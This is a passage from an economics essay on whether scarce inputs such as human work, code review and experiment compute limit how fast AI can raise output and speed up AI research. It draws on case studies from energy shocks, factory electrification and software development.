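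Jones's own data on capital's share of income raise another doubt. If σ were 1, the share would stay constant, as it nearly did in the US economy as a whole, at 31% in 1960 and 34% in 1996. But it often changed within industries, falling from 41% to 22% in motor vehicles and rising from 13% to 46% in leather. Jones attributes such movements to the short run, which would mean that the short run can last for decades. Changes in workers' bargaining power could also cause these movements.

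Even a high measured σ would not rule out a bottleneck, because σ can fall as one input grows. For example, the firms in a town might sell tax returns and roof repairs. A tax return takes nine hours of desk work and one hour on site, a roof repair takes one hour of desk work and nine on site, and customers value the two equally. With 500 hours of each kind of work, the firms complete 50 tax returns and 50 repairs. As desk hours increase, the firms shift towards tax returns and complete one more job in total for every ten extra desk hours. An economist measuring σ at this stage would conclude that desk work and site work are perfect substitutes.

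At 4,500 desk hours, the firms do 500 tax returns and no repairs. Every hour of site work now goes into tax returns, and more desk work adds no output. σ has dropped from infinity to zero without any change in how people do either job. In a real economy with many products, the drop would be more gradual, but an estimate based on small changes could still miss it completely.

Low estimates can mislead in the opposite direction, because a laboratory that has never had more than 100 units of thought has had no reason to look for technique C.

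### Research aimed at the scarce input

In Jones's model, researchers search blindly, and substitution comes from choosing among the techniques they happen to find. Real firms can aim their research, and Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed technical change*, identifies two forces that determine where. Scarce inputs are expensive, so finding ways to use less of them is profitable. But a technology that works with an abundant input has a bigger market. Which force is stronger depends on σ.

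A small improvement in the use of an input raises output roughly in proportion to that input's share of costs. Suppose hours and thought each account for half of the laboratory's costs, and thought then becomes ten times as plentiful. At σ = 0.5, the share of hours rises to 91%, so firms would put most of their research into saving hours. At σ = 2, thought's share rises to 76%, and they would do better to find more uses for thought. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to work on a scarce input when σ is below 1, which is also when its scarcity limits output.

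Trammell and Korinek (2023) apply this reasoning in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Firms can accumulate machines much faster than the workforce grows, so as long as the two are complements, firms gain more from technology that makes workers more productive than from technology that improves machines. Once AI can substitute closely enough for workers, the reverse is true. On this view, research to relieve human bottlenecks would be most intense before AI can do the tasks itself.

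New technology can also replace old tasks with new ones. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have modelled an economy where this happens and people are more productive at the new tasks. In a simple version, where the number of tasks and the proportion that only people can do stay the same, output grows as it would if people kept getting better at a fixed list of tasks. Replacing tasks this way repeatedly raises the limit that human work places on output, without changing σ.

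The new tasks can become bottlenecks too. Trammell and Korinek warn that a forecast based on how quickly AI is taking over today's catalogued tasks could seriously underestimate how much work is left to automate, since new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. They also argue that this cannot continue forever, because people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that had all of them could do any new task that people could. Until such machines exist, whether replacing old tasks with new ones relieves a bottleneck depends on how much scarce human work the new tasks need.

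### Energy after the oil shocks

The oil shocks of the 1970s made energy, a vital input, much more expensive within a few years. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, used US data to estimate how easily capital and labour could replace energy, and found a very low σ in the short run. When σ is close to zero, firms can hardly use less energy without producing less, so if energy makes up 5% of costs and its price doubles, its share rises to nearly 10%.

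Over a longer period the economy did adapt. Hassler and colleagues estimate that energy-saving technical change sped up sharply when the oil shocks hit, and they infer that other inputs can replace energy to a significant extent in the long run. This is what we would expect from Jones's argument, in which techniques are rigid at first and the search for new ones begins once the price has changed.

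Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012) found in *Energy-Saving Technical Change* that, over the medium run, energy-saving technology tended to advance faster when technology that saved capital and labour advanced more slowly. This would make sense if both drew on the same limited pool of research effort. AI could ease that limit by supplying more researchers.

It is harder to say how much of the saving came from new techniques in the ordinary sense, because the study infers energy-saving technology from the energy that the whole economy uses to produce its output. If Americans bought fewer energy-intensive goods, or imported them instead, the effect on measured energy use could look the same as that of more efficient engines. Energy saving also adds up slowly. At 2% a year, for example, halving the energy needed per unit of output would take 35 years.

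### Germany without Russian gas

Germany had much less time to adapt in 2022. Russia had been supplying about 55% of Germany's natural gas. In March, less than two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Rüdiger Bachmann, Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and other economists forecast that losing this gas would reduce Germany's output by 1% to 3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called the economists' use of mathematical models irresponsible.

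Russia sharply cut gas supplies to Germany in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that Germany used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in previous years. Since Russia had supplied 55% of Germany's gas, this suggests that lower use covered a little over a third of the gap, and gas from other countries and from storage covered the rest.

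Industry reduced its gas use by 26% and households by 17%. Some of the industrial saving came from substitution within factories. One firm, for example, switched its glass-melting furnaces from gas to fuel oil. Some came from lower output, as production in energy-intensive sectors such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%. These losses did not spread far because manufacturers could import gas-intensive products such as ammonia, and industrial production as a whole declined only slightly.

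GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022, shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures don't measure the cost of losing the gas, because nobody knows how much the economy would have grown with it. But, as Moll and colleagues point out, if the loss had been 12%, GDP would otherwise have grown by around 12%, which is absurd.

Even a very small elasticity of substitution (σ) makes a big difference. Gas accounted for about 1% of German spending. If σ between gas and everything else were zero, a 20% cut in gas would reduce output by 20%. At σ = 0.05 the loss is 2.7%, and at σ = 1 it is 0.2%. Industry leaders who said that their processes could not do without gas may have been right about those processes but wrong about the economy, because customers can switch to other products and suppliers even when a furnace can only run on gas.

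A σ of 0.05 helps much less when the imbalance is large. In the same formula, losing half the gas would reduce output by 36%, and if gas stayed fixed while everything else became unlimited, output would rise by only 27%. AI would create the second kind of imbalance, hugely increasing the supply of thinking while the supply of something else stayed fixed or grew slowly. Germany's experience is therefore good evidence that an economy can cope with a moderate shortage of an input that seemed irreplaceable, but weak evidence that output could grow many times over without more of that input.

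Imports also helped Germany, but that option may not be open to everyone. When a German company buys ammonia from abroad, the foreign producer uses the gas instead. One country can do this during a local shortage, but if a shortage of laboratory time held back research everywhere, there would be nowhere to import it from. Households also saved some of their gas by sitting in colder rooms, a loss that GDP barely measures.

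Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, credits good policy for much of the outcome, because such forecasts assume that the government leaves price signals and incentives in place. The same condition applies to research. If a committee hands out equipment time for free, nobody pays more when it runs short or profits from finding a way to use less.

### How far AI could shorten the adjustment

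Building on Jones's 2003 paper, Forethought suggests that AI systems could reorganise AI research within days or weeks. Inventing techniques for a new mix of inputs is thinking work, so millions of fast AI workers could do years of it very quickly, and outside observers might never see the period of low σ.

The 2003 paper offers another explanation for the delay. A firm may be able to choose almost any mix of capital and labour before it buys a machine, but once installed, the machine needs a crew of a certain size. The economy then adjusts only as fast as firms replace their machines. Jones accepted either explanation, since both give a σ that rises over time. For AI, it matters a great deal which explanation is right, because faster thinking speeds up invention much more than it speeds up the replacement of machines.

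If people take three years to find a new technique and one year to build and test it, AI workers that think a thousand times faster would cut the total from four years to about one year and a day. If finding it takes one year and building and testing take three, the same workers would cut the total only to a little over three years. The German glass furnaces are probably closer to the second case. People already knew that fuel oil burns, so most of the delay must have come from converting the furnaces and arranging the fuel.

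AI research is a more favourable case for Forethought's argument, since a new technique is often just new software for the same chips. AI workers may be able to build it in minutes, but they still have to find out whether it works. Jones's model leaves out this step by assuming that researchers know exactly how much of each input a technique needs as soon as they find it.

Testing a new technique can use up the input it is meant to save. Suppose AI workers come up with technique C overnight, and the laboratory wants to compare 500 results from C with 500 from A before trusting it. The results from C take 25 hours of equipment time and those from A take 500. If the laboratory gives up all its other work, it can finish in just over five weeks. If it can spare only a tenth of its equipment hours, the comparison takes a year, however fast the AI workers think.

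## Reorganising work so that the hard step shrinks

A firm can also reduce its need for a scarce step by changing who does which part of the work and in what order, without inventing a new technique. Drexler's *The Bypass Principle* is largely about this kind of redesign. He thinks people underestimate it because obstacles are easier to see than ways around them.

### Drexler's three levels

The smallest change is to split up a job. A programmer agrees with users on what the software should do, designs it, writes the code, tests it and perhaps runs a team. AI can take over some of these tasks long before it could replace the programmer. In the terms of the restaurant example, this is mostly automation, since every step is still there.

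A bigger change is to redesign the process. Developers now find out what users want through long rounds of meetings. Drexler imagines replacing many of these meetings with AI systems that talk with all the users in parallel, notice where their wishes conflict and suggest options as they go. People would still decide what they want, but they would spend much less time waiting for one another.

Drexler expects competitors to replace established organisations that refuse to change or are too rigid to do so. A manufacturer's customers care about what it delivers and hardly at all about how it works inside, so a new firm built around AI can take the manufacturer's place in a supply chain without persuading anybody in the old firm to change. Drexler applies the same idea to regulation, where AI could design products to comply from the start.

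Most of this is prediction, but Drexler makes one claim that is precise enough to test. He argues that if AI can do 90% of the work in a production system, the same human effort could produce about ten times as much, so dwelling on the remaining 10% would be a mistake.

### When 90% automation means ten times the output

Suppose a report takes ten hours of work and AI takes over nine of them, or 90%. Someone who used to finish one report in ten hours can now finish ten in the same time. This tenfold gain follows only if the 90% is a share of working time across the whole process.

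A large gain at one stage can add little to the whole process. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a trial in a motor factory where a robot took over soldering cables, a task that had taken more than half the time at one stage of production. The output of that stage could rise by 81% to 99%. But the stage took up only about a tenth of the 53 minutes needed to make each motor, so the estimated gain for the whole process was about 5%.

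The people whose time AI saves must also be able to do the work that remains. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, assumes by default that people move freely to the tasks AI cannot yet do. As with the research budget in Benjamin Jones's model, this raises the ceiling on output but does not remove it. If AI supplies 90% of the work without limit, output can rise at most by these factors:

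| σ | Nobody moves to the remaining tasks | Everybody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

Drexler's figure is correct if every report still requires the full remaining hour (σ = 0) and everyone can do that hour's work. If instead a senior partner must spend that hour approving each report, and junior staff did the other nine hours of work, the firm saves nine hours of wages per report but produces no more reports than before.

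AI may also create new work for people. If someone has to spend ten minutes checking each hour of work that AI takes over, a report takes two and a half hours instead of one, and the tenfold gain becomes fourfold.

Finally, there has to be demand for ten times as many reports. Amodei suggested in May 2026 that once AI does 90% of a job, everyone will work on the other 10%. The economist Joshua Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in this position might have less legal work to do, so that firms need fewer of them. Each lawyer would still get through ten times as much work, but the total need not rise.

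### When learning carries over between tasks

Drexler's arithmetic treats each hour that AI takes over as equally useful. In *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper by Philip Trammell (2026), the first hours automated are worth much less than the last, because doing one task makes a worker better at related ones.

For example, a researcher might spend ten hours each on collecting data, cleaning them, analysing them and interpreting the results. While cleaning the data, she notices oddities that help her later. Suppose that for every task she hands to a machine, each task she keeps takes three hours longer. Handing over one task cuts her total from 40 hours to 39. Handing over two cuts it to 32, three to 19, and four to zero. Each additional task she hands over saves more time than the one before, from one hour for the first to 19 for the last.

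In Trammell's model, workers keep doing some tasks that machines could do, much as a researcher might reasonably go on cleaning her own data. Automation therefore has little effect on output until it covers most of a workflow, his term for a cluster of tasks with strong carry-over between them. The gain from automating that much is larger if machines also learn by doing and can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person.

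*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, studies that last possibility, in which data from one task help machines perform others. But in its simulations, when tasks are complements, the automated share grows only roughly in line with the logarithm of time. If the share rises by some amount between the first year and the tenth, the next rise of that size takes until the hundredth. Stronger carry-over between tasks gives automation a one-time boost but doesn't change its long-run pace.

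### One check at the end of a chain

Human checking is the obstacle in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. Production in this model is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and then check the result, repeating this until the AI succeeds. AI can also do several steps in a row, an "AI chain", in which case the person checks only the final output. If one check takes t hours and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the chain takes an average of

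t / (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)

hours of human time. A longer chain fails more often but needs no extra checks along the way.

The paper gives an example with three steps, which take a person 25, 6 and 8 hours by hand (the paper doesn't specify a unit of time, so hours are illustrative). Checking one AI attempt at each step takes 25, 3.5 and 4 hours, and the AI succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is considered separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, and the total is 35.4 hours. If AI does all three in a chain, an attempt succeeds only about a quarter of the time, but each check takes 4 hours, so the work takes 15.6 hours on average. The AI then does the middle step even though a person is much better at it.

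This result depends on assuming that the final check catches every mistake made anywhere in the chain and takes no longer than checking the last step alone. If a thorough check of the whole chain took more than about 9 hours instead of 4, the firm would do better without the chain. A program that either passes or fails its tests may come close to meeting the assumption, but a long report with a wrong number in its second table does not.

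The order of the steps matters too. In another example, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If they alternate, AI is not worth using and the work takes 28 hours. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can chain them and the total falls to 24.2 hours. In Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Peyman Shahidi, who co-wrote the paper, compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer prepares material in one block, which AI could do in a chain, whereas a tutor prepares it a little at a time between a student's questions.

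Better AI can therefore make little difference for a long time and then a large one. In a two-step version of the example, work by hand takes 14 hours. As the AI's reliability on the easier step rises from 50% to 92%, the total time falls by less than 4 hours. Above 92%, chaining both steps becomes worthwhile, and the last eight percentage points save more than 6 hours. Shahidi says that until a firm reaches such a threshold, the costs of adopting AI outweigh the gains. That loss can't arise in the model, where a firm can always keep working by hand. It would have to come from something the model leaves out, such as the cost of retraining people.

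Over a longer period, the firm can also change which tasks each job includes. Every hand-off between workers takes time, because one has to explain to the next what they have done. But a worker who does many different things needs more skills, and the firm pays for those skills even while the worker does something simple. If AI takes over the skilled parts of a job, one person can more cheaply cover everything that remains, which would remove a hand-off. But AI could also make hand-offs quicker, which would encourage narrower jobs.

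### Where people already use AI in a workflow

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* also tests whether real AI use has this pattern. One dataset is O*NET, a US government database that breaks more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. The paper matches each task with human ratings of whether AI could speed it up and records of whether people used Anthropic's Claude for it. Because O*NET lists tasks in no particular order, a language model arranged each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence. A second dataset covers 525 groups of business activities, such as procurement, in the order that practitioners recorded.

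Tasks that people do with AI tend to be next to each other. The average run of such tasks is 1.45 tasks long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. These runs are very short, but both averages are higher than when the tasks are shuffled at random.

A task is also more likely to involve AI if a neighbouring task does. The raw difference is 11 percentage points, which falls to 4 to 6 points in comparisons of tasks within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. That is still sizeable, given that people use AI for only 13% of all the tasks. The effect of tasks two places away disappears in these stricter comparisons.

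The evidence on scattered tasks is mixed. Among business processes with equal shares of tasks suited to AI, an increase of one standard deviation in the dispersion of those tasks goes with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in AI use. For occupations, the February version reported an effect, but the October 2026 version finds no clear effect and suggests that the sequences from the language model are too inaccurate to reveal it. This is plausible, but the business data also have a weakness, because their AI ratings are borrowed from similar O*NET tasks. All these tests measure AI use rather than output, so although the pattern of use fits the model, they don't show whether rearranging the work would make it faster.

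### Spending the saved time on the last task

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, ask what happens when people spend the time automation saves them on the tasks they still do. In an "O-ring" process, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one badly done task can spoil the whole result. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who can spoil a song by being only mostly on the beat. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do.

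Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has six hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it. The quality of the whole job is the product of the three. Working alone, she spends two hours on each task, and the result is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Now suppose a machine can do any of the tasks at quality 2, as well as she did. If it takes one task, she can spend three hours on each of the others, and the result is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. If it takes two, she can spend all six hours on the third, and the result is 2 × 2 × 6 = 24. If it takes all three, the result falls back to 8.

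To replace her at the last task without lowering quality, the machine would have to reach 6, three times as good as she was at the start. It is optimistic to assume that her work keeps improving in proportion to the time she spends on it, but the example shows how a task can stay with people long after machines match their original performance. Partial automation here triples the quality of the result, but each unit still takes six hours of her time. That would be a large gain in a hospital, but it would not help a firm that wanted to treat ten times as many patients.

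Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes the return to automating the others. Their model, like the two before it, therefore implies that the number of tasks AI can do is a poor guide to its effect on output.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The best-known case of delayed reorganisation is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Long shafts wasted energy, so owners packed the machines onto several floors near the engine. They placed each machine where a shaft ran, regardless of the order of the work.

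When electric motors became available, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. Later they installed a motor for each group of machines, and eventually for each machine. Once the shafts were gone, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one section without stopping the rest.

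This took about 40 years. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920. Productivity growth in US manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to the growing use of motors.

In the chain model, firms reorganise when AI becomes good enough. But electric motors were good enough long before most factories reorganised around them, so that delay must have had other causes. AI could shorten the delays from some of these causes more than from others.

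One cause was that engineers and architects had to work out how to design a factory without shafts, and others had to learn it from them. AI could do this much faster, and once one AI system had found a good layout, every other system could use it.

Electricity was also expensive at first and became cheaper as utilities built bigger power stations and networks. AI could plan these better, but somebody would still have to build them.

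The cause that was hardest to overcome was that the old factories still worked. An owner who has already paid for a building will keep it as long as running it costs less than building and running a new one. If firms replace 4% of their factories each year, half the old ones are still in use after 17 years, even if everyone knows the best design from the first day. AI could shorten this delay too, but only with designs so much better than the old ones that it is worth replacing factories sooner. New firms have no old factory to keep, which is a good reason to take Drexler's third level seriously.

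### More code, slightly more software

Software firms have no heavy machinery to replace, so they should be able to reorganise quickly. The amount of code has grown dramatically, but writing code is only one step towards finished software, and the amount of finished software has grown far less where researchers have measured it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone until they finish a task. For developers who adopted all of them, activity rose by these factors:

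| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The paper attributes the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each stage, and estimates an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. If the AI's contribution made up half the cost of a stage, an unlimited supply of it would raise that stage's output by only 26%. If developers work the same hours and produce 30% more releases, each release takes 23% less human time. Drexler's tenfold gain would require cutting that time by 90%.

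These measures probably exaggerate the gap. AI can write long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines may not mean 17 times as much useful work. A release counts once whether it adds one feature or ten, and many teams publish on a fixed schedule. The study also covers little of the software that companies write for their own use. But even the rise in pull requests is much smaller than the rise in code, and a σ this low would be hard to explain by measurement problems alone.

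### Review as the next bottleneck

Even when code is plentiful, somebody has to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where checking became a problem. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

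The company came close to its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept growing with experience. With stricter controls for changes that affected all developers at once, the estimated gain was 1.5 times. Pull requests became larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

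By the end, about 90% of the pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, but output had doubled, not risen tenfold as in Drexler's 90% case. The label shows only who wrote the code, and writing code was only part of the engineers' work. The gains were concentrated in newer codebases and barely present in the oldest ones. Old code seems to slow reorganisation much as old factories did, although rewriting a program may be easier for AI than rebuilding a factory.

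Review did become the next bottleneck. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company shrank the bottleneck by automating part of the review work and doing less of the rest.

It is less certain whether this was safe. Developers did not have to undo or repair more changes than before, which is evidence that quality held up. But they can only undo mistakes that somebody notices, and fewer people were reading the code closely. Poor design choices can also take years to cause problems. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can ease steps that take people too much time, as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Some code review meets that condition, but a reviewer may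 also need to know why a colleague built something in an odd way years ago.

The results suggest that the σ of 0.25 for software can change. Demirer and colleagues measured how much finished output rose while people still did most of the later steps. One of those steps changed within a year at the company that He and colleagues studied.

Adoption by users may be harder to speed up than review. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased, and a larger share of apps find hardly any users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data are consistent with either explanation. The marketplace data also leave out people who get around the problem by asking an AI to write a small program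 for their own use, so that they never have to find one in an app store.

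## Scarce computing power for AI experiments

After writing the code for a new training method, AI developers usually have to train some models to find out whether the method works, and that takes chips. Computing power for such trials, or experiment compute, is the best-known candidate for a bottleneck in AI research. If it is one, millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for the same chips. There could then be no software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating while the stock of hardware stays fixed.

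Tom Davidson's paper for Forethought adds a second step to the objection. An optimist might accept that experiments will eventually limit the speed of progress, but expect that speed to stay high. The sceptic answers that new ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of experiments, however well designed, would yield less and less.

### How fast research could go on a fixed stock of chips

Hardly anyone has measured σ between cognitive labour and experiment compute, so sceptics use estimates from other industries. Davidson says economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If both inputs matter equally today, as he assumes, the maximum speed-up in AI progress ranges from 2 times at the lowest estimate to 100 times at the highest. The ceilings mentioned earlier, nearly six times at σ = 0.71 and 32 times at σ = 0.83, fall within this range.

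It would take an enormous amount of extra thinking to get near the higher ceilings. With the same formula and a fixed stock of chips, the pace of progress would rise by these factors:

| Increase in cognitive labour | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

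Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, and he concludes that a shortage of chips would probably not matter much until late in an explosion. The table supports this conclusion for a tenfold increase, where the columns hardly differ. But by a thousandfold increase, research is already three times as fast at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83.

That point could come early. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so the chips could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

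Even σ = 1 would not guarantee an explosion. Progress accelerates only if the returns to research are above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put the returns between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI, with wide margins of error. These figures ignore the need for chips. Ho and Whitfill guess that experiment compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If so, and if σ is 1, adding AI researchers without adding chips would bring only a third of those returns, or 0.4 to 0.6. Because that is below 1, AI progress would jump when the new researchers arrived and then gradually slow down.

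### Better researchers need fewer experiments

The borrowed estimates of σ come from firms that had more or fewer workers, whereas AIs doing research would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if a company's staff were all as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. That would be a big gain from the same chips, but none of the eight has seen such a company.

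*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) similarly measures how much chip time an AI model needs to match human experts on a benchmark of eight tasks. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI system writes the code and runs it on a single chip, so the model's own coding ability makes little difference. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. Human experts attempted the same tasks under the same conditions, and the model is compared with the best human attempt at each task. If the model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its "compute multiplier" is 2.

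Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, a 2023 model. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A multiplier of 2.3 raises the ceiling as much as having 2.3 times as many chips would, and the ceiling would keep rising if the multiplier kept doubling.

This may not carry over to the largest models. Frontier training uses far more computing power than a single chip, and the tasks give quick, clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The quality of the final results has also improved much more slowly than the multiplier, doubling every 14.6 months. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained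 a truly new component, but the human experts didn't produce any either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one.

A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same project. The best models perform about halfway between a naive forecaster, who assumes each score will equal the last one, and a perfect forecaster, who would still make some errors because training is partly random. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap between the naive and perfect forecasters by October 2030.

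### Thinking takes chips too

AI researchers also run on chips, so replacing experiments with more thinking still uses scarce computing power. Suppose a laboratory uses 20 of its 100 chips to run AI researchers and 80 for experiments. To double the amount of thinking, it has to move 20 chips away from experiments, which cuts the number of experiments by a quarter. The change is worthwhile only if each remaining experiment becomes at least a third more useful.

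Davidson mentions an extreme case in which an unlimited number of AI researchers do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads and so need no experiments. This shows that thought can in principle replace experiments completely, although doing the arithmetic this way would take vastly more chips than training the network.

The evidence on less extreme cases is mixed. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that plans at length before trying anything. With a budget of a million tokens per task, including those used for planning, it made 112 research attempts across six tasks, while a rival system with the same budget made 158. Its results were comparable or better, so the planning made up for the smaller number of attempts.

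Extra thinking was less cost-effective in TasteVal. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The total cost rose by 53%. Their figures imply that the extra thinking cost around $140 per attempt, while all 40 hours of chip time cost $100. For the same money they could have rented a second chip for the whole attempt, though it wouldn't have helped with experiments that have to run one after another.

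Using computing power to think through an experiment's design should be more worthwhile for large experiments. Spending another $10,000 on the design of a $10 million training run adds only 0.1% to the cost, so even a slight improvement in the result could justify it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no public data on how much computing power developers use to run AI researchers, so how they divide their chips in practice is unknown.

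### Is a ceiling of six times believable?

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and a ceiling below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking. They could run smaller trials, stop failing trials early, improve every piece of software and come up with much better ideas. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller trial, so he thinks estimates from manufacturing exaggerate the problem. He admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

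The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied with a stronger version of the argument. He imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, a slow thinker called Bob. Bob could use the same formula to show that billions of superintelligences would make research only a few times faster than his, yet real companies are already much faster than that. Davidson answered that his version of the formula applies only when more of either input would still be valuable. That seems true today, since companies pay huge salaries and researchers ask for more chips, whereas Bob could not use the chips he already had.

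Greenblatt also estimated that experiment compute has grown about 100 million times in 13 years, while the number of people working on frontier AI has grown perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. At σ = 0.71, if compute grew 100,000 times as much as labour, compute's share of costs would fall from a half to about 1%, but nothing like that has happened. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of training models.

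This persuaded Davidson that σ is probably above 0.83 if the scarce input is computing power in general. But he noted that the scarce input might be experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown at least as fast as developers' supply of chips, so the number of such experiments developers can run has hardly grown and may have fallen. In that case σ could be low even though computing's share of costs has not collapsed.

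### Four developers, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried both definitions. Their data have 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ from how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 using raw computing power as the input, which means there is no ceiling on the progress that extra researchers can add. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they used frontier-size experiments as the input instead. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

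A hypothetical example shows how the same records can support both answers. A developer starts with 10 researchers and runs 10 experiments a year. A decade later, wages are the same and each calculation costs a tenth as much. But the best models are now so large that a useful experiment takes 1,000 times as many calculations, so it costs 100 times as much. The developer now has 100 researchers and still runs 10 experiments a year.

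If we count calculations, their price fell tenfold and the developer responded by using 100 times as many per researcher, so σ is 2. If we count experiments, their price rose a hundredfold and the developer cut the number per researcher only tenfold, so σ is 0.5.

The right way to count depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu include a number in their model for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a trial at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run 1,000 times as many trials. A one-off gain of this kind raises the limit on useful experiments but doesn't remove it. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, they could keep running more useful experiments on the same chips.

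Neither estimate of σ is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how developers divide computing power between research and training, a ratio of 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took only 10% of the computing power for research and development.

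The higher estimate also depends heavily on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. With equal weights, that would bring back a ceiling, though a high one of about 300 times. They also point out that if raw computing power were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues now call the findings inconclusive.

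### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

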